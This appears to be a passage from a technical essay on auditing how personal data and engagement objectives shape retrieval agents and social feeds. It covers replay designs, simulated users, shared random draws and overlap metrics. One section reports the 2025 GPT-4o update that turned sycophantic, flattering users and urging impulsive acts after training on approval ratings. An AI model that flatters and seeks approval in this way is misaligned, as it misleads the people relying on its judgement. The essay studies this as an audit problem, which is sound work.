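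The engagement ranking showed angrier tweets than newest first did, by 0.47 standard deviations. Its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Participants also felt worse about their political opponents after reading them. Overall, participants wanted the tweets in the engagement feed slightly more (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted its political tweets less (0.18). An auditor who used newest first as the reference would conclude that engagement ranking gave people roughly what they wanted, or a little better, except in politics.

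The researchers then built another reference from the participants' answers. Each person had rated about twenty tweets, and the ten with the highest ratings became that person's stated-preference feed. The engagement ranking necessarily does worse than this reference at giving people what they say they want, because no other ten of those tweets could score higher. The tweets it selects are also angrier, more partisan and more hostile than those in the stated-preference feed.

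But the stated-preference feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile mainly because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. An auditor who cares about people seeing both sides might therefore prefer the engagement feed to the one users asked for. Milli and colleagues treat this part of the study as exploratory. They had only about twenty tweets per person to rank, and the engagement algorithm had already picked half of them.

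A more recent study of X combined two references and found a wider gap. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring for others or respect for tradition. They also measured which values appeared in posts from the accounts each person followed, and which of those posts the algorithm promoted. The posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. For the values the algorithm promoted among those posts, the correlation was −0.15. The gap was much wider for Democrats than for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

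Both studies use the accounts people follow as a record of what they chose, but that record partly depends on the algorithm. Milli and colleagues point out that people are more likely to follow an account if the algorithm has shown it to them. Gauthier and colleagues measured this effect in the summer of 2023 by randomly assigning X users in the United States to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 users. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, 11.7% of the users switched to the algorithmic feed were following conservative accounts at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People kept following such accounts after the algorithm was turned off, so a long-time user's chronological feed already reflects some of the algorithm's earlier influence.

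A retrieval agent could influence its own reference in the same way. Someone who asks for a brand of melatonin by name may have learned the name from the agent last month. The name is part of the stated request, so both runs receive it, and the audit can't show where the user learned it.

### What the same-model reference misses

The same-model reference keeps any engagement objective that the deployed agent has. Suppose that the deployed agent cites two shop blogs with the user's history and one without it. Suppose also that a version of the agent trained without any engagement objective would cite none. Write $s$ for the number of shop blogs cited, $\theta_E$ for the deployed agent and $\theta_0$ for the version without the objective. The total difference splits in two:

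$$s(p,\theta_E) - s(\varnothing,\theta_0) = \underbrace{s(p,\theta_E) - s(\varnothing,\theta_E)}_{\text{effect of the personal data}} + \underbrace{s(\varnothing,\theta_E) - s(\varnothing,\theta_0)}_{\text{effect of the objective on everyone}}$$

The same-model audit measures only the effect of the personal data, which here is one blog. The other blog appears in both runs, so it cancels out. To measure directly what causes that blog to appear, the auditor would need $\theta_0$, a version of the agent that the provider has probably never trained.

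Epstein and colleagues note that a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like in the ranking code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023. They also found that Democrats tended to reply to posts that went against their own values. They suspect that the algorithm learns from those replies, though they haven't tested this causally. An auditor who deleted one user's replies would remove what the algorithm had learned from that user, but the heavy weight on replies would remain, along with any effect it has on everyone's feed.

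In a language model the objective is harder to find, because training spreads it through the whole model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this can happen, using a failed update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update reached users in late April 2025, and OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI reported that the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

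OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

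OpenAI doesn't describe thumbs-up ratings as an engagement objective, but for the audit they have the same effect as one. The ratings changed the one model that everybody used, so deleting a single user's memories would not have undone the change. If someone had asked ChatGPT during those few days whether to leave their job and sell candles, it would probably have praised the plan with or without their personal data. An auditor would then have found no excess divergence and might have taken the praise for an unbiased assessment. A same-model audit could have caught part of the problem, because OpenAI saw cases in which a user's stored memories made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy in general.

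An auditor could instead rerun the request, with the same personal data, on the version of the model from before the update. That would isolate the effect of the update as a whole, including its changes to memory and its fresher data. The auditor would still need to measure something other than how often users approve of the answers, because that is a poor way to find out whether a model has learned to seek approval. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new model on a small number of users, and the results looked good because those users liked it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

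Outside auditors may not be able to get the older version, so an independent agent is the more practical check. If the deployed agent cites shop blogs even without the user's history, and agents from three other developers don't, the auditor has a reason to look into how the provider trains and ranks. This doesn't prove a fault, because the agents also differ in model and index. If every developer trains on similar ratings, their agents may share the same fault, and the comparison would not reveal it. Most audits should therefore start with the same-model reference, which can show whether this user's data mattered, and add independent agents to look for problems that affect all users.

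### The assumed typical user

An agent without personal data still has to make assumptions about the user. If the user asks for running shoes, it has to choose between men's and women's, and between road and trail. OpenAI's Singapore itinerary without memory, for instance, suited a tourist who likes landmarks and food halls. After the GPT-4o update, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI acknowledged that a single default can't capture every preference.

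The reference agent's assumptions about the user affect how an auditor should read the size of a divergence. Suppose the reference agent, asked for five dinner recipes, assumes that the user eats meat. The deployed agent has one stored fact about each of two users, that one eats meat and the other is vegetarian. The meat-eater's five recipes match the reference, while all five of the vegetarian's differ. The deployed agent used the same amount of personal data in both cases, but an auditor who looked only at the divergence would conclude that it personalises heavily for the vegetarian and not at all for the meat-eater. In general, the less a person resembles the assumed user, the more personalised their results will seem.

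An auditor can often find out what the agent assumed by adding a detail to the request. If the recipes stay much the same when the request says the user eats meat, but change when it says the user is vegetarian, the agent assumed by default that the user eats meat. The auditor should report such defaults, especially when comparing groups of users. The default may itself come from an engagement objective, if the provider trained the agent on whatever most people clicked.

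A provider that runs the reference itself could also tune it to resemble the deployed agent, so it is better for an outside party to hold it.

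## Replaying a session with the personal data removed

To replay a session with one question, the auditor only has to send that question again without the user's history. But in a conversation, the user writes each new message after reading the last answer. If the user's click history brought two shop blogs into the first answer, the second message may ask about something the user read on one of them. An auditor who copies that message into the reference run brings back part of the click history's effect.

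Suppose the melatonin session continued for two more turns. One of the shop blogs praised slow-release tablets, so the user asked, "Do slow-release tablets work better?" and the agent cited three shop pages. The user then asked, "Which brand is best for under $20?" and the agent cited four more. That makes nine shop pages over three turns, and the auditor wants to know how many are due to the click history.

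### Three ways to replay a conversation

The simplest method is to send the user's logged messages to the reference agent in order and let it write its own replies. Its first answer cites no shops. It then gets a question about slow-release tablets, which its own answer never mentioned, and cites one shop page. In the last message, the user asks for a brand, so the reference agent cites four shop pages, as almost any agent would. That makes five in total, so this method attributes the other four of the nine shop pages to the click history.

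That figure is right if the user would have typed the same words whatever the agent had said. Usually they wouldn't have, and the effect of the data then tends to look too small, because the logged messages steer the reference agent towards the topics of the audited run. Some messages, such as those that mention "the second one", also stop making sense in the replay. Replacing that phrase with the product's name fixes the message but carries a little more of the audited run into the reference run.

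Another method is branching. At each turn, the auditor gives the reference agent the logged conversation so far, including the deployed agent's replies, and asks only for the next reply. The auditor saves that reply for comparison and returns to the log for the next turn, so the user's messages still fit the replies before them. The reference agent normally may not see the deployed agent's replies, but the auditor includes them here to find out what the personal data added at this turn, given everything said before it. Suppose the deployed agent cites two, three and four shop pages over three turns, and the reference agent cites none, two and four. The click history then accounts for two pages at the first turn, one at the second and none at the third, because by then the conversation mentions so many shops that the history makes no further difference.

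Researchers use similar designs to find out why agents fail. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a review of this work, describes a method for teams of agents that fixes the history before one decision, samples alternatives to that decision, and measures what follows. But an auditor can't get the effect on a whole session by adding up the effects at each turn, because the sum leaves out how the first answer changed what the user asked next.

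To account for how the agent's answers change what the user asks next, the auditor can have a language model play the user, reading the reference agent's answer and writing the next message. In the melatonin session, the reference agent's first answer cites a clinical guideline that recommends a talking therapy for insomnia before any tablets. The simulated user asks how well the therapy works, then how to find a course. No shops appear in this replay, so the method attributes all nine pages to the click history. But if the real user had already decided to buy melatonin, they would have asked for a brand anyway, and the true figure would be closer to four.

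If $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ the deployed agent's reply, the audited run produces $a_t = g(u_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1}, p)$. The three reference runs replace it with

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{logged messages:}\quad & a'_t = g(u_{1:t},\; a'_{1:t-1},\; \varnothing)\\
\text{branching:}\quad & a'_t = g(u_{1:t},\; a_{1:t-1},\; \varnothing)\\
\text{simulated user:}\quad & a'_t = g(u'_{1:t},\; a'_{1:t-1},\; \varnothing)
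\end{aligned}
$$

where a prime marks anything that the reference run or the simulated user has written afresh. In the invented session, the number of shop pages comes out as follows.

| Run | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Total | Attributed to the click history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited run | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | |
| Logged messages | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Branching | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Simulated user | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

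All three methods give the same result on the first turn, because the user wrote that message before seeing any results, so the auditor should report that turn separately. For later turns, branching is better for testing whether the agent used personal data, and a simulated user is better for measuring how that affected the whole session. Replaying the logged messages works well when the user's later messages don't depend on the agent's answers, as when someone shopping for a coat adds that it must be waterproof.

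A simulated user has to take part in both runs. If a person wrote the messages in the audited run and a model wrote them in the reference run, the two runs would differ even if the agent ignored the personal data. The model playing the user can be given the real user's budget and tastes, since these would have shaped the real user's questions. But it shouldn't volunteer anything the user never said, because that would pass personal data to the reference agent.

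### Two field experiments with simulated users

Two groups of researchers have run simulated users on live platforms. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) replayed real people's YouTube histories through bots, programs that operate an account. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. For the main experiment, the researchers picked 125 stretches of 120 videos each. In 32 stretches, the person's news viewing was almost entirely centrist, and in the other 93 it included a lot from far-right channels.

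For each stretch, four bots running at the same time watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same viewing history for all four. One, the control, then watched the next 60 videos that the person had watched. The other three followed only recommendations. One always took the first video that YouTube listed beside the current one, one picked at random from the top 30 in that list, and one picked at random from the top 15 on the home page. Because YouTube gives different recommendations even to identical accounts, the researchers repeated the experiment 2.6 times per stretch on average.

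The bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the control bot's, and the gap was widest for the people who had watched the most far-right content. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly explain what they watch, and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it.

Their experiment keeps the history and removes the user's choices, so it doesn't show how YouTube's use of the history affects its recommendations. An intent-only audit would instead remove the history and keep the user's request. A bot with no history might have received even more moderate recommendations. The control bot also has the same weakness as a replay of logged messages. YouTube may have recommended some of the 60 later videos to the user, in which case part of what the researchers count as preference came from the recommender.

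A second experiment tested how long old data keeps affecting recommendations. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a heavy far-right viewer's history, then switched to a centrist viewer's. After 30 to 40 centrist videos, far-right videos had nearly vanished from the list beside the video, however long the earlier history was. On the home page, a few still appeared after 90 centrist videos, and they faded more slowly after the longer history. Two parts of one service can evidently keep using the same data for different lengths of time, so an auditor who has deleted a history should test each part separately. In a simple version of this test, the researchers reused accounts after clearing the watch history and found no trace of the earlier topics in the first recommendations.

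The bots replayed several months of a person's viewing in two or three days, partly by watching each video for half as long as the person had. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that this changed YouTube's response much, but they can't rule it out.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) used a language model in place of fixed rules. They wrote 14 personas based on census and survey data, each describing an imaginary American's age, gender, location, race, education and politics. GPT-4o received a persona and a series of posts on X, and for each post it chose whether to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. The researchers planned 80 accounts per persona, or 1,120 in all, but many failed verification during creation, so only 826 ran. The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of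 the US presidential election, to 28 November.

For each persona, one group of accounts gave X the persona's own details, and three other groups each changed one detail, giving a birth date from another age bracket, a display name that suggested another gender, or an IP address in another place. GPT-4o's instructions stayed the same, so if the groups' feeds differed by more than chance, the changed detail was the cause. For each account, the researchers measured how much more content of certain kinds, such as political, toxic or polarising content, the algorithmic feed contained than the chronological one.

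Averaged over all the personas, the details made little difference. Of 18 estimated effects, two were statistically significant at the 5% level, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. But for all six types of content, the researchers could reject the hypothesis that the details had no effect on any persona. Of the 252 estimates for individual personas, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The same change increased a type of content for some personas and reduced it for others, so the effects cancelled out in the average. Morosini and colleagues call the analysis of individual personas exploratory, since they planned only 20 accounts for each combination of persona and detail. Still, an auditor of a retrieval agent who averaged over all users could wrongly conclude that personal data has no effect.

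In this experiment, "holding behaviour fixed" means holding the instructions fixed. Accounts that saw different posts reacted to different posts, much as a simulated user asks different questions after different answers. The researchers argue that GPT-4o doesn't need to behave like a real person, because any constant bias cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona. A bias does cancel out if it adds the same amount to both groups, but not if it depends on which posts the model sees. GPT-4o also used X strangely, opening the replies to 57% of posts and following 13 authors over 243,259 decisions. It judged each post in a separate call, with no memory of earlier posts. A simulated conversation can't work that way, because the user's third question depends on the first two answers.

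### What to hold fixed

The two runs should differ only in the personal data. The auditor has to match the model version, instructions, tools, search index, country, language, date, any location the request refers to, and settings such as how long the agent may search. An agent with time for ten searches will find pages it would miss with three.

The auditor also needs to keep the personal data fixed. By the time the auditor reruns the melatonin session, the agent may have saved a memory from it, for example that the user wants slow-release tablets. A new audited run would then use data that didn't exist when the user asked the first question. The auditor should copy the data as it stood before the session and restore that copy before every run, because each rerun may also add to the history.

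A session can be hard to repeat even when the agent makes no new decisions. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed 71 failed sessions from AppWorld, a test environment with simulated apps, by rerunning the agent's recorded code without calling the model. With the recorded settings restored, 42 sessions matched the original in their printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

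Most of the extra mismatches were trivial differences in printed login expiry times. When Liu and Lu ignored the printed output, 66 sessions matched without the resets and 70 with them. But in four sessions the output and test results matched while the database contents did not. An auditor who compares only the final citations could likewise miss a difference in the searches or pages behind them, and that difference might affect the next turn. It is best to log every query, result list and opened page, and to say which of these the comparison covers.

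Nobody outside the provider can freeze the live web. Saving the pages from the audited run isn't enough, because the reference agent may search for something else, and the saved copy will have no results for that query. Frozen search results like Hagar's would hide any effect of the personal data on the search.

The auditor starts the audited run and the reference run at the same time, as Robertson and colleagues did with their two browser windows, then repeats the pair over several hours or days. If a news story breaks or a shop's site goes down, both runs are equally likely to be affected. If the session is a month old, the auditor has to rerun the audited side as well, because comparing last month's answer with today's reference would count a month of changes to the web and the model as personalisation.

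### On average, or in this session

Suppose the auditor runs the first melatonin question 100 times with the click history and 100 times without it. A shop blog is cited in 60 of the answers with the history and 40 of those without it. Setting sampling error aside, the history raises the chance of citing a shop blog by 20 percentage points. The user may also want to know whether the answer they actually got would have cited a shop blog without the history, but these runs don't settle that separate question.

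*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for separating the two claims. The auditor specifies an intervention, an outcome, and a metric that turns the outcome into a number. Here the intervention is removing the personal data, the outcome is the list of sources, and the metric is 1 if the list includes a shop blog and 0 if not. An interventional metric measures what happens when someone makes the change, as the 200 runs do. A counterfactual metric starts from what did happen and measures what would have happened if one thing had been different.

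They apply this to how much control people have over their recommendations. Their "future-$k$ reachability" is the highest probability of getting a particular item that a user could achieve by choosing how to rate the next $k$ sets of recommendations, with the system responding after each one. "Past-$k$ reachability" is the highest probability the item could have had today if the user had rated the last $k$ sets differently, with the recommendations in those sets unchanged. In their example, a user sees almost nothing but cat videos. The past metric measures whether the feed would be more varied now if the user had rated those videos badly, while the future metric measures whether it will change if the user starts watching dog videos.

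For the audit, let $S_p$ be the metric when the agent has the personal data and $S_\varnothing$ the metric when it doesn't. The two claims concern

$$E[S_p] - E[S_\varnothing] \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(S_\varnothing = 0 \mid S_p = 1).$$

The expression on the left is the average effect. The one on the right is the probability that a shop blog which did appear would have been absent without the data. Sharma and colleagues warn that counterfactual quantities are hard, if not impossible, to obtain in practice, because nobody can observe the same session both ways. The auditor can still put limits on this one. If $a$ is the share of runs that cite a shop blog with the data and $b$ the share without it,

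$$\max\left(0, \frac{a-b}{a}\right) \;\le\; P(S_\varnothing = 0 \mid S_p = 1) \;\le\; \min\left(1, \frac{1-b}{a}\right).$$

With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.4$, the probability lies between one third and 1. Out of 100 runs, 60 cite a shop blog with the history and 40 would cite one without it, so at least 20 of the 60 cited one because of the history. All 60 could have done so, if the 40 runs that would cite a shop blog without the history are exactly the 40 that don't cite one with it.

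The limits are closer together when the effect is large. If 98 of 100 runs cite a shop blog with the history and only 2 of 100 do without it, the probability that the history caused the citation is at least 98%. The auditor can then say with some confidence that the history put the shop blog in this user's answer, if the reruns match the conditions of the original session. If the effect is smaller, the auditor can say only that the history made the blog more likely to be cited.

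### Sharing the random draws

The range is wide because each run involves chance. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a component called the sampler draws one. If the auditor could repeat those draws exactly without the history, any change in the answer would come from removing it.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called Gumbel-max sampling. At step $i$ the model gives each token $t$ a probability $D_{i,t}$. The sampler adds a random number $U_{i,t}$, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total:

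$$\text{token}_i = \arg\max_t \left(\log D_{i,t} + U_{i,t}\right)$$

This selects each token with the probability the model gave it, but all the randomness is now in $U$, which a second run can reuse. In one of the paper's examples, a model says that its favourite colour is blue, the colour of the sea. If someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues with new random numbers, it thanks the user for asking. With the original random numbers, it says that purple is the colour of lavender, which keeps the form of the first answer.

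The same approach can make the average effect cheaper to measure. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, compared different models on the same questions with shared and with separate random numbers. Sharing leaves the average difference unchanged. If two scores $X$ and $Y$ tend to rise and fall together when the runs share random numbers, it also makes the estimate less noisy:

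$$\text{Var}_{\text{separate}}(X - Y) = \text{Var}_{\text{shared}}(X - Y) + 2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(X, Y)$$

Using shared draws reduced the number of samples needed for the same precision by up to 75% when the models were very similar, but by almost nothing when they were very different. The audit uses the same model with different prompts, so the saving should be largest when the user's profile barely changes the model's probabilities.

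Shared random draws give a definite answer for the claim about one session, but that answer depends on an assumption. Corvelo Benz and colleagues work out the case in which each run chooses between two options. Whether to cite a shop blog is such a choice, and in the earlier example the probability of citing one is 0.6 with the history and 0.4 without it. If the two runs use separate draws, 36% of pairs have a shop blog only with the history and 16% only without it. If they share draws, the figures are 20% and 0%. The average effect is 20 points either way, but separate draws suggest that 60% of the shop blogs that appeared with the history would have been absent without it, while shared draws suggest one third, the lowest value that the limits allow.

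The low figure comes from a property called counterfactual stability: if the sampler picked an option, and a change makes that option relatively more likely, the sampler picks it again. Chatzi and colleagues point out that other samplers could produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. If the provider uses a Gumbel-max sampler and has kept the random numbers, the answer describes how that system would have behaved; otherwise, it describes a system the auditor has assumed.

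Outside auditors rarely have the random numbers or the model's probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers plausible random numbers from a finished text, but this also requires access to the model. Reusing the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, may not be enough either. Once the two runs differ in length, the same draw can be used for a different word, so Chatzi and colleagues store the generator's state for every token. None of these methods controls the search engine. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that hosted models add further variation. Rounding depends on how the provider groups requests, so the output can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove chance.

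Agents raise a further problem, because the same token can mean different things in two runs. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text adventure in which a player meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. When the player meets a lion instead, option 2 is to face it. Shared draws favour option 2 again, although the cautious player would presumably hide. Similarly, if a retrieval agent opens search results by number, result 2 may be a shop blog in the audited run and a clinical guideline in the reference run. Pona and colleagues instead sort actions by meaning, such as cautious or brave, and work out the counterfactual from those categories. An auditor could sort sources into shops, news and medical research, which would at least avoid treating two "result 2" choices as the same decision.

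### Finding the stage where the data acts

If removing all the personal data changes the results, the auditor next has to find where the data had its effect. In the formula from Li and colleagues, the data can enter at query rewriting ($Q$), retrieval and ranking ($R$), and selection and writing ($G$). The auditor can start from the reference run and restore the data at one of these points at a time.

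Suppose that in the first turn of the melatonin session, restoring the click history only for query rewriting brings back one of the two shop blogs. The agent again searches for "best melatonin supplement for sleep", and that blog ranks high enough for the agent to cite it. Restoring the history only for ranking brings back neither blog, because the neutral query finds no shop blogs to move up. Restoring it only for selection also brings back neither. The other blog appears only when rewriting and ranking both have the history, because rewriting has to find the page and ranking has to move it up.

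An auditor who removes the data from one stage at a time gets a different answer. Taking the history away from rewriting loses both blogs, and taking it away from ranking loses one. The losses add up to three, although there were only two blogs to lose. Shah describes the same double counting when two steps jointly cause an agent to fail, and uses Shapley values to correct it. These average each step's contribution over every order in which someone could add the steps. For the melatonin session there are six orders, and the averages are

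$$\phi_Q = \tfrac{9}{6} = 1.5, \qquad \phi_R = \tfrac{3}{6} = 0.5, \qquad \phi_G = 0.$$

These add up to two, and query rewriting accounts for most of the total, with ranking accounting for the rest. With three stages, the auditor must run eight combinations many times each. Shah tested the method on an artificial process in which two steps had to go wrong together, and the method gave the two steps almost equal values, 0.44 and 0.45.

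A provider can switch the data on and off inside its own system. An outside auditor can do part of this by reusing the logs. If the reference agent is given the deployed agent's query and the shop blogs reappear, the query is enough to explain them. *CausalFlow* (2026) uses a similar procedure to diagnose failed agents. It replaces one step, keeps everything before it and reruns everything after it. A rewritten query can also carry personal data into later stages. If the agent searches for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco", the query passes the user's diet to the model that writes the answer, even if the auditor has withheld the profile from that stage. The effect of restoring personal data to the query-rewriting stage therefore includes whatever the later stages do with the query.

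Rerunning the later stages also gives them new random draws. Shah found that this can make an early step with no real influence seem to matter, because rerunning from that step also redraws the later decision that does matter. The auditor can correct for this by rerunning from the same step without changing anything and using those runs as the comparison. If the shop blogs appear and disappear just as often when the agent rewrites its query with the click history as without it, the click history didn't bring them in through the query.

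## Telling a real difference from run-to-run variation

A retrieval agent often cites different pages when it gets the same question twice. To find out whether the click history affected the melatonin answer, the auditor needs several runs with the history and several without it. The history is a likely cause of the differences only if runs from different groups differ more than runs from the same group do.

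### Scoring the difference between two lists

The Jaccard index is the number of sources that two lists share, divided by the number of different sources across both:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index is 1 when two lists contain the same sources and 0 when they share none. In the melatonin session, the two lists of five shared three out of seven distinct sources, so the index was 3/7, or 0.43. If they had shared only two, it would have been 2/8, or 0.25. Subtracting the index from 1 gives a distance, so an index of 0.25 becomes a distance of 0.75, and a larger number means a larger difference.

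An index of 0.25 is hard to interpret without knowing how the agent scores on identical runs. If it normally repeats four of its five sources when it gets the same question, its identical runs score 4/6, or 0.67, and 0.25 is a sharp drop. If its identical runs average 0.30, then 0.25 is close to normal.

The Jaccard index also ignores order, although a shop blog in first place probably influences a reader more than one in fifth. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the first source in each list, then the first two, then the first three, and gives less weight to each further step:

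$$\text{RBO}(A,B) = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d} \cap B_{1:d}|}{d}$$

The fraction is the share of the top $d$ sources that the lists have in common. The auditor chooses $p$ between 0 and 1. At $p = 0.7$, agreement on the first source alone carries 30% of the weight, and at $p = 0.9$ it carries 10%.

The sum has infinitely many terms, so it must be adapted for a finite list of sources. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) stops the sum at the end of the shorter list. With $p = 0.9$, two identical lists of five then score 0.41 instead of 1. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) extrapolates from the agreement seen so far, which gives identical lists a score of 1.

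An RBO score is hard to interpret unless the auditor reports $p$ and whether the score was extrapolated. Suppose the audited run lists the two shop blogs first, then the news article and the two reviews, while the reference run lists the two reviews first, then the news article, the guideline and the public health page. With $p = 0.9$, this pair scores 0.10 if the sum stops at the fifth source and 0.46 with extrapolation. With $p = 0.7$ and extrapolation, it scores 0.24. That score would rise to 0.88 if the three shared sources came first in both lists, in the same order, though the Jaccard index would still be 0.43.

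ChatGPT cited no sources in 57.8% of the repeated runs that Schulte and colleagues collected, because it often answered without searching. They leave out pairs of runs in which both source lists are empty, whereas Busch-Geertsema and colleagues count two empty answer lists as perfect agreement. For an audit, it is best to report the share of runs that cited anything as a separate result. If the click history makes the agent more likely to search, an auditor who drops the empty lists will miss that effect.

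The auditor also has to decide whether a match means the same page or just the same domain, such as any page on one newspaper's site. Matching by domain misses some real changes. A medical database holds reviews that favour melatonin and reviews that don't, so an agent could swap one for the other without changing the domain. Matching by page can count one article as two, because an article may have several addresses. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of research on how websites get into AI answers, lists redirects, tracking parameters and translated versions as common causes. It recommends keeping the original address, the final address, the domain and, where possible, a fingerprint of the page's text. Matching by domain is usually enough to show whether an agent sends someone to shops, but the auditor needs to match by page to show whether it presents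 the same evidence.

Neither kind of overlap shows whether a difference matters to the user. Two answers can cite ten different systematic reviews and be equally good. So the auditor should also measure an outcome, such as the number of shop pages or the price of the recommended product. If the agent recommends a £48 train ticket in one run and a £31 ticket in the other, an overlap score would not show the £17 difference.

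### How much identical runs differ

Sielinski (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, sent 200 questions on each of three topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins) to Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity once a day for nine days. For a typical pair of answers to the same question, the Jaccard overlap between the cited domains was about 0.30 on Gemini, between 0.33 and 0.40 on SearchGPT, and 0.50 on Perplexity. Gemini almost never cited the same set of domains twice. Answers with many citations were about as stable as answers with few.

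The pages could have changed over nine days, so Sielinski also sent the running questions every ten minutes for about four hours. The citations still shifted from one batch to the next. Schulte and colleagues found similar variation with Swiss consumer questions. Depending on the topic, average source overlap was 0.34 to 0.42 between consecutive days and 0.32 to 0.43 between runs within 24 hours, so most of the variation appears within a day.

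Agents that search for longer can vary even more. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times. Each report cited about 79 pages, but the median overlap between two reports was just over 0.01, or roughly two shared pages. The reports overlapped more in the companies, hacker groups and other named things they discussed, with a median of 0.12. This was one prompt on one system, so other prompts may give quite different figures.

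An overlap near zero makes the measure almost useless for an audit. If identical runs already differ by 0.99, removing the personal data can increase the distance by at most 0.01. The auditor would have to use a coarser measure that varies less between identical runs, such as the types of source or the products the agent recommends.

Published figures for the same engine also differ widely. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 100 queries twice at the same moment on three Google systems. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sent each of 200 prompts to three engines 50 times for Germany and 50 times for the United States, collecting 60,000 responses in four days. The table gives the overlap between identical runs in four of the studies. The figures are means, except Sielinski's, which are medians.

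| Study | A match means | Gemini | ChatGPT or SearchGPT | Perplexity | Google Search products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sielinski | Same domain | 0.29–0.31 | 0.33–0.40 | 0.50 | |
| Schulte and colleagues | Same cited source | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.28 | AI Mode 0.32 |
| Busch-Geertsema and colleagues | Same domain | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.85 | |
| Grossman and colleagues | Same page | 0.46 | | | AI Overviews 0.66, ordinary results 0.78 |

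Perplexity scores 0.28 in one study and 0.85 in another, but the prompts, dates and collection methods all differed, and Busch-Geertsema and colleagues counted every source that Perplexity displayed. When they scored the items listed in the answers, differences between prompts made up about two thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, engine and country together made up less than 5%. An auditor therefore has to measure the normal level of variation by repeating the melatonin question itself, and can't take it from someone else's study or even from another session on the same agent.

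Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't eliminate run-to-run variation. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) used that setting and asked questions that could be answered with yes, no or neither. When they repeated the questions five minutes later, up to 27% of the answers had changed. Martinez points out that the temperature setting doesn't hold the search index constant, or what the engine retrieves from it. The index matters more over longer periods. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated queries after two months, the two runs shared only 18% of pages for AI Overviews, compared with 45% for Google's ordinary results.

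Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per prompt to estimate how often an engine mentions a brand, and at least eight to estimate how often it cites a source. They found that this many runs brings the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) below 0.10. That is probably enough for sources that an engine nearly always or nearly never cites. But for a shop blog that appears in half of all runs, eight independent runs give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 8}$, or about 0.18.

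Identifying which item an engine most often puts first can take many runs. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs were almost always enough to identify a clear leader. But when the two most frequent first items were within ten percentage points of each other, eight runs identified the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs did so about 60% of the time.

Martinez suggests repeating the measurement until the margin of error is narrow enough for the decision at hand. The auditor shouldn't keep adding runs until the difference becomes statistically significant, because checking after every run and stopping at the first significant result produces far more false alarms than intended.

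### Control accounts and the 11.7% figure

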